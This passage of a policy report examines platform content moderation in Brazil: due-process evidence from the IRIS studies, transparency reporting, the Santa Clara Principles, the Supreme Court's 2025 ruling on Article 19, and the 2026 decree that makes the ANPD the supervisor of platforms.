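Even requiring a new reviewer for appeals is not settled practice. The Board asked Meta to stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions. Meta replied in January 2026 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and in June it still listed the work as in progress.

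### Brazilian complaints and court cases

IRIS, a research institute in Belo Horizonte, has published two studies that help test InternetLab's proposal. Google funded the project behind both, though IRIS states that it worked independently. *Complaints about content moderation procedures on social media* (Silva, Gertrudes and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,081 complaints about Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok and YouTube on Reclame Aqui, a Brazilian consumer website. Of these, 449 concerned moderation, and about 244 of those concerned the procedure for removing posts or suspending accounts.

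Of these 244 complaints, 52.46% were mainly about inadequate reasons, 9.02% about a lack of notice, and 22.54% about appeals the platform had not answered. Most of the rest came from people who had no way to appeal or could not find one. Almost all of these problems fall under InternetLab's rules, and the unanswered appeals are further evidence that the rules need a deadline.

The match is close partly because the researchers took their categories from earlier work on due process and put general complaints about moderation in a separate group. People who complain on a consumer website are not typical users, and some may have broken the rules they said they did not understand. The study is better evidence of what frustrated users want than of how often platforms fail. IRIS also combined the results for all five platforms to avoid ranking them, so readers cannot see how YouTube, which Google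 owns, compared with the others.

In *Court decisions on due process in social media content moderation*, Silva, Dutra and Santarém (2025) analysed 191 rulings on users' lawsuits against platforms, published in five Brazilian states between September 2022 and August 2024. Users won the return of their account or post in 84.8% of the rulings. In about 84%, the judges found that the platform had not adequately justified its action. One judge criticised a platform for saying only that an account had broken community standards, without identifying the behaviour responsible.

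Many users won because the platform failed to explain itself, which strongly supports InternetLab's rule on giving reasons. Their wins do not show that they had done nothing wrong, and IRIS suggests that judges might have upheld some suspensions if the platforms had followed a fair procedure. Only 7.9% of the rulings expressly mentioned due process in moderation, and 28.3% cited no law when deciding the moderation dispute. All the rulings came before Brazil's Supreme Court gave platforms a legal duty of due process in 2025.

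The rulings are weaker evidence about individual posts than about accounts. Of the 191 cases, 181 concerned suspended accounts, most of them used for work, and only four concerned removed posts, probably because suing is expensive. For a single post, an appeal within the platform is usually the only practical remedy. São Paulo supplied 128 of the rulings, and the researchers used narrower search terms there than in the other states. People with weak cases may also have decided not to sue, so the 84.8% success rate does not mean that 84.8% of all suspensions are wrongful.

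### Individual appeals and mass errors

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek objects to treating moderation as a series of individual decisions. Brito Cruz and colleagues cite her article *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) for the view that platforms also need systematic decision-making. On this view, an appeal may restore a post but does not change the software, rules and staffing that caused the mistake.

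The Board's calculation supports her objection. It found that if Meta made 100 million enforcement attempts a day with 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes. If a tenth of the affected users appealed and all won, 900,000 mistakes would remain, and the same system would make another million the next day. Many users would not appeal, and one of InternetLab's focus group participants said that people do not even know they can.

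In InternetLab's research, Monteiro and colleagues combine appeals with public information about a platform's rules, its use of software and the number of moderators it employs in the country. The 2023 study adds figures on reversed decisions, so that outside researchers can find gaps in automated moderation and design better tools. If many successful appeals involve the same slang term, for example, the platform has good reason to retrain its classifier.

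That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest, and those people may differ from other users. A platform would learn more by also having reviewers check a random sample of its decisions, including posts it left up. Publishing the results would put pressure on the company but would not force it to fix anything. Douek's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but not a good reason to deny them to someone who has lost an account they need for work.

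### Labels and warnings

Platforms can also leave a doubtful post up and add information to it. *Contribuição sobre as estratégias de verificação de informação na América Latina* ("Contribution on information verification strategies in Latin America"), which InternetLab sent to the Oversight Board, presents evidence on how Latin Americans regard this approach. The evidence came from research with Rede Conhecimento Social, including six discussion groups, 13 interviews and a July 2024 survey of 6,065 people in 19 countries.

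About nine in ten respondents said they did not share posts that platforms had labelled false or manipulated, and a similar share approved of warnings. But only 19% fully agreed that warnings were effective, mainly because people thought platforms labelled too few posts. Eight in ten said they used the comments under a post to check information. InternetLab argues that weakening or ending labelling programmes could therefore do harm, although badly applied labels can also silence people.

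The survey is much larger than the 2023 focus groups, but it records what people say they do, and some may share labelled posts without admitting or remembering it. The survey is therefore good evidence that warnings are popular, but much weaker evidence that they stop false information from spreading.

The submission does not name the case it addresses, but it was probably Meta's plan to expand community notes, which let users add context to posts, beyond the United States. The Oversight Board announced its review of the plan in *Board to Review Meta’s Plans to Expand Community Notes* (November 2025). In its 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board found that notes could improve discussion if they were fast, numerous and hard to manipulate, but could be risky under repressive governments and during some elections or crises. InternetLab's figures concern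 platforms' own labels and ordinary comments, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether Latin Americans would trust notes written by other users.

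## Transparency reports, the Santa Clara Principles and Brazilian law

An appeal can correct one moderation decision, but the public learns little from it about the millions of others. People depend instead on transparency reports, the figures that platforms periodically publish about their moderation. In 2021, InternetLab set out what these reports should contain. Brazilian law now requires reports too, but narrower ones than InternetLab described.

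### What a useful report contains

Monteiro and colleagues said platforms had improved their reporting of governments' removal requests, but found few details about how companies enforced their own rules. Most figures were worldwide totals. The researchers wanted platforms to publish the number of posts and accounts flagged and removed, broken down by format (video, audio, image, text or livestream), by place and by the source of the flag, such as software, another user or a government order.

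The table below uses invented figures for an imaginary platform to show what a worldwide total can hide.

| Invented example | Posts removed | Mistaken removals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, flagged by software | 60,000 | 18,000 | 30% |
| Brazil, flagged by users | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
| All other countries | 9,900,000 | 198,000 | 2% |
| Worldwide | 10,000,000 | 218,000 | 2.2% |

A company that published only the last row could truthfully say that about 98% of its removals were correct, even though one in five removals in Brazil was a mistake. Most of the mistakes in Brazil began with software, perhaps because a classifier handled Portuguese badly. If the number of mistakes in Brazil doubled, the worldwide error rate would rise only to 2.4%.

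The data on InternetLab's 2021 list would fill in only the first column of this table, because the list includes flags and removals but not the results of appeals or random checks, which would help to estimate mistakes.

Monteiro and colleagues also wanted platforms to use common measures so that people could compare them. This is difficult because platforms moderate in different ways. Reddit, for instance, enforces some rules itself and leaves others to the volunteers who run each community. Counting the volunteers' removals might make Reddit look much stricter than Facebook, but excluding them would omit much of the moderation that Reddit's users experience.

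### Election rules and the riot in Brasília

InternetLab returned to the subject after Brazil's 2022 election. Borges, Brito Cruz and Cintra (2023), in *Compromisso com a democracia* ("Commitment to democracy"), mapped the election rules of nine platforms heavily used in Brazil. They did the research in the first half of 2022 and revised it between January and May 2023. The International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad, supported the work. Google and TikTok, whose platforms were in the study, also funded InternetLab in 2023.

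All nine platforms except Telegram had some policy on elections. Most of the social networks banned false information about where and how to vote. Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn banned election advertisements, while Facebook and Instagram accepted them from authorised advertisers, labelled them and kept them in a public library for seven years. No social network had adequate rules on all four problems the researchers examined: unfounded claims of fraud, advertisements, the accounts of candidates and public figures, and calls for insurrection.

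The rules were weakest for the periods before and after the election. Only Twitter explicitly covered misleading claims about the outcome. After Jair Bolsonaro lost, his supporters gathered outside army barracks to demand military intervention, and on 8 January 2023 a crowd stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

Five days earlier, someone had posted a video on Facebook that urged people to besiege Congress. Users reported it seven times, and all seven moderators who reviewed it decided that it broke no rule. Meta later called the decisions a mistake and removed the video on 20 January, twelve days after the riot. More specific rules might have helped, but Meta already banned incitement to violence, so the failure was at least partly in how the moderators applied the existing rules.

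The Oversight Board took up the case, and InternetLab submitted a comment. Meta told the Board that it had no comprehensive data on election-related reports from Brazil and no particular measure of whether its election work succeeded. Borges and colleagues argue that platforms need such measures because raw counts are ambiguous. Removals may rise because enforcement has improved, because users posted more, or because the company widened its definition of a violation or became less tolerant.

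They recommend publishing prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to violating posts. If 5,000 of 10 million views are of violating posts, the prevalence is 0.05%. Publishing this figure gives a platform a reason to limit how many people see a harmful post, as well as to delete it eventually. But the result depends on the company's judgement of what breaks its rules. If the reviewers who measured prevalence had judged the Brasília video as the seven moderators did, its 18,000 plays would have counted as harmless. Prevalence also doesn't measure false positives, so it needs to appear beside figures on mistaken removals.

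InternetLab accepts that platforms must keep some details secret to stop people from evading the rules, but rejects this as an excuse for vague reports. It also runs AcheARegra, an online collection of platforms' rules, because companies scatter them across websites, blog posts and spokespeople's statements. The 2023 study covers what these rules said but does not audit transparency reports, and its criticism of those reports relies partly on a statement by other civil society groups.

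### The Santa Clara Principles

InternetLab took much of its thinking about disclosure from the Santa Clara Principles and later helped rewrite them. Human rights organisations, advocates and academics launched the first edition in 2018, alongside a series of American conferences on moderation. In it, they asked platforms to publish numbers on removals and suspensions, notify the users affected and let them appeal.

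In 2020 and 2021 a broader coalition revised the text after consulting more than 50 organisations and individuals. The 2021 edition names InternetLab as one of its 14 authors and lists it among the organisations that submitted comments. IRIS, the Belo Horizonte institute, and Facebook also sent comments. Monteiro and colleagues confirm that InternetLab took part in the revision. Neither source attributes any particular passage or change to InternetLab.

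The new edition covers advertisements as well as ordinary posts, and it treats reducing a post's reach as a decision that a platform must explain. It also adds two recommendations that were missing from the appeal rules InternetLab had proposed that August. People who report a post should be able to contest a decision to leave it up, and companies should consider faster appeals for urgent material, such as political posts during an election.

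Under the current Santa Clara Principles, companies should use software to moderate content only when they have high confidence in its accuracy. They should also publish accuracy rates, including differences between languages, and report how many users successfully appeal when software first flagged their post. These figures would largely fill the missing columns in the table above and give researchers evidence about a platform's own system. InternetLab had no such evidence when it tested drag queens' tweets on a separate tool.

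Under a new principle on cultural competence, moderators should understand the language and the political and social context of the posts they judge, and companies should publish data on their moderators' languages and locations. The Brasília video shows why this data should not be relied on too heavily. Meta told the Oversight Board that its moderators for Brazil spoke fluent Portuguese and knew the culture, though they worked in Europe. Data on their language skills could have looked good, but they still missed a call to besiege Congress a few days before the siege.

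Under the 2021 edition, companies should also tell users when a state body has asked for action against their post, and disclose formal and informal arrangements with the state. This matters in Brazil, where the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), the court that runs elections, has agreements with several platforms. Under one of them, WhatsApp set up a channel through which the TSE could report election disinformation without a binding order. Such a channel may be useful, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials are using it fairly unless the platform publishes how often the court uses it and with what result.

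### What an endorsement is worth

By the time the second edition appeared, twelve companies had endorsed the Principles, including Apple, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and GitHub. According to the new text, many of the largest companies had become more transparent since 2018. But three years after the first edition, Monteiro and colleagues still found mostly worldwide totals, and in 2023 Meta lacked basic figures on the Brazilian election. The court rulings that IRIS studied also came after these endorsements, and in most of them judges found that platforms had not justified their actions.

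An endorsement is weak evidence of what a company does, because the Principles include no procedure for checking compliance and a company loses little by supporting a text that nobody can enforce. These companies also endorsed the short 2018 edition, which was much less demanding than the 2021 one.

Critics also question whom civil society groups represent when they help set such standards. Voters did not choose these groups, and a company can consult them to make its rules look more legitimate without giving the public any power. Some advocates want platforms to remove more abuse while others fear censorship, and a consultation may favour whichever side has more money or a better legal argument.

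The criticism is partly justified here. Many of the 14 authors are digital rights or civil liberties organisations, and the Principles cover wrongful removals in more detail than abuse that stays online. But a demand that platforms publish figures is easier to defend than a demand for particular speech rules, because people on both sides can use the figures. The broader consultation also included groups from outside the United States, though taking part did not necessarily give them a vote on the result.

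### A voluntary standard as a model for law

In August 2021 InternetLab used the first edition of the Santa Clara Principles as a starting point for regulation. The second edition, which names InternetLab as an author, says the Principles "are not designed to provide a template for regulation."

The two positions are compatible up to a point. The same edition recommends that governments consider how to encourage transparency, including through regulation. InternetLab had also drawn on a report by Al Sur, a coalition of Latin American digital rights groups, and did not propose copying the Principles into a statute. A legislator can reasonably borrow the idea that users deserve reasons for moderation decisions without adopting every measure on the list.

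The warning still matters because a small company can skip a recommended statistic that it cannot afford to collect, but may be fined for skipping one that the law requires. Monteiro and colleagues had also warned that demanding duties could strengthen the largest firms. The 2021 edition partly addresses the problem by setting broad principles for every company and reserving the detailed ones mainly for the largest or most mature. A law that drew on the Principles would need a similar division.

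### The Supreme Court narrows Article 19

The STF set new rules for platforms in Brazil before Congress could agree on any. On 26 June 2025 it ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 of the Marco Civil, which made platforms liable only if they disobeyed a court order, was partly unconstitutional. STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* describes one of the two cases behind the ruling. A teacher sued over an online community, and the court ordered the platform to delete it and pay damages. The platform appealed, arguing that it owed nothing because it had obeyed the order.

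The parties then filed thirteen motions asking the court to clarify its decision. The court settled them on 17 June 2026 and declared the ruling final, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*. The resulting rules, which WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987* also summarises, apply until Congress passes a new law.

| Content or service | When a platform is liable |
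|---|---|
| Most unlawful posts, and accounts reported as fake | It leaves them up after a notice, unless a diligent review finds reasonable doubt that they are unlawful |
| Attacks on someone's honour, such as defamation; private messages and e-mail | It disobeys a court order |
| Unlawful content in paid advertisements or boosted posts, or spread by artificial means | Even without a notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in time |
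| Mass circulation of listed grave content, such as terrorism or child sexual abuse | Its measures fail systemically; a single post is not enough |

Before the ruling, InternetLab defended Article 19 as a remedy for the excessive removals that notice and takedown had encouraged. In *From Shield to Scrutiny*, two of its staff, Massaro and Reis (2025), later called the ruling a "landmark decision", which describes its importance rather than its merits.

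By InternetLab's earlier reasoning, the first row of the table is the most worrying. A platform that keeps a doubtful post after a notice must pay for a careful review and may have to defend the decision in court, while deleting the post is usually cheaper. The defence of reasonable doubt weakens the incentive to delete but does not remove it. The exception for attacks on honour probably does more to protect speech, because powerful people often complain of defamation when they dislike what others write about them, and they still need a judge's order to make a platform liable.

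Baker McKenzie notes that the court set no deadlines for removing posts or answering notices, and did not define what makes a notice valid. The 2025 judgment also left electoral law and the TSE's own rules in place, as the law firm BMA pointed out, so the election channels that InternetLab studied operate under separate rules.

### Due process and annual reports

The STF also ordered platforms to adopt rules on notices, due process and annual transparency reports. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government specified some of the details in *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026), a month before the court finished its clarifications. The decree took effect in July.

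Under the decree, a person who sends a notice must identify themselves, the post and the possible offence. The platform must confirm that it received the notice. It must also give the sender specific reasons for removing or keeping the post and explain how to contest the decision. If it removes the post, it must give the author the same information. Platforms must also act against abusive notices, and must consider context, including satire, before removing a post as criminal.

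This comes close to InternetLab's proposals on notice and appeal, and goes further by giving rights to people who report a post. But the detailed steps start when someone sends a notice, so they would not clearly apply if Instagram's software removed a harmless breast cancer post without a complaint. The decree does require every platform's terms to provide for due process, which may cover such a removal, but it does not define due process. InternetLab's proposal would have covered the removal because it applied to any restriction, however the platform found the post.

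The annual reports have the same limitation. They must cover notices, advertisements and paid boosting, but the decree does not expressly require the number of posts that a platform removes under its own rules, the share of those posts that software detected, or the results of appeals. A platform could therefore comply while leaving out most of its moderation.

Even so, figures on notices would be valuable, because the ruling's greatest new risk of excessive removal comes from notices. If platforms removed nearly everything that people complained about and users then won many of their challenges, InternetLab's old fear would have come true. Researchers could check this only with the number of notices, the decisions and the reversals for each kind of alleged offence, none of which the decree lists. The regulator could ask for these breakdowns when it sets more detailed rules.

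### Who should supervise the platforms

In 2021, Monteiro and colleagues were wary of giving this work to a new authority. The European Union was then planning national coordinators for digital services, modelled on its data protection authorities. InternetLab thought it would be risky for Brazil to copy this plan. It cited Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, which was conceived as an independent body but which the government had attached to the presidency. InternetLab suggested trying codes of conduct first, or strengthening forums that include government, companies and civil society.

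Five years later, the decree made the ANPD the supervisor. By then the ANPD had become a regulatory agency, and Rodrigues and Carrara (2026) argue in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados* that this increased its capacity to enforce the law. Rená (2026), in *O Tecnobrega da regulação de plataformas*, calls the ANPD the best arbiter available for now because, in his view, Congress has deliberately failed to act. Neither argument shows whether the agency can resist pressure from a president, which was InternetLab's main concern.

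The decree usefully bars the ANPD from telling a platform to act on an individual post, or penalising it solely for keeping or removing one. The ANPD must instead judge how the platform handles notices as a whole. This makes it harder for officials to silence a particular critic, and gives platforms less reason to guess which posts the government wants removed. The decree also counts some forms of self-regulation as evidence of good faith, which leaves room for the codes of conduct that InternetLab preferred.

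A riskier clause requires platforms to remove misleading advertising after a notice from a consumer authority or, if the advertisement concerns public policy, from the Advocacia-Geral da União, the federal government's legal office. This allows the government's lawyers to object to paid criticism of its policies, and a cautious platform may not want to argue with them. The clause covers only advertising, and fraudsters do invent government benefits to cheat people. Still, the capture that InternetLab predicted under Bolsonaro's draft could happen here on a smaller scale, so platforms should publish the Advocacia-Geral's notices separately.

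The ANPD may also have to compete with ministries. *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported in September 2026 that technology companies feared a new Justice Ministry initiative would weaken the agency. The companies have an interest in who regulates them, but their complaint overlaps with InternetLab's. The president can dismiss ministers at will, so moving decisions from the agency to a ministry would bring them closer to presidential control.

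*Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reports that an organisation called ABLE has also asked a court to suspend the decree, arguing that the government had not studied its impact and that it could favour giant companies and drive out small ones. The decree lets the ANPD set different requirements for small platforms but does not oblige it to. In its clarification, the STF recognised that the government may regulate this subject within constitutional limits. This makes a general challenge to the government's authority harder to win, but does not resolve the complaint about the missing study.

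In October the ANPD opened a channel for complaints about platforms that break the new rules. Macia (2026), in *ANPD abre canal para denúncias contra redes sociais por descumprimento de decretos*, reports that the agency will analyse complaints together and examine them individually only in exceptional cases. That should help it find repeated failures, such as a platform that never explains its removals. A user contesting the removal of a single post will usually still have to appeal to the platform or sue.
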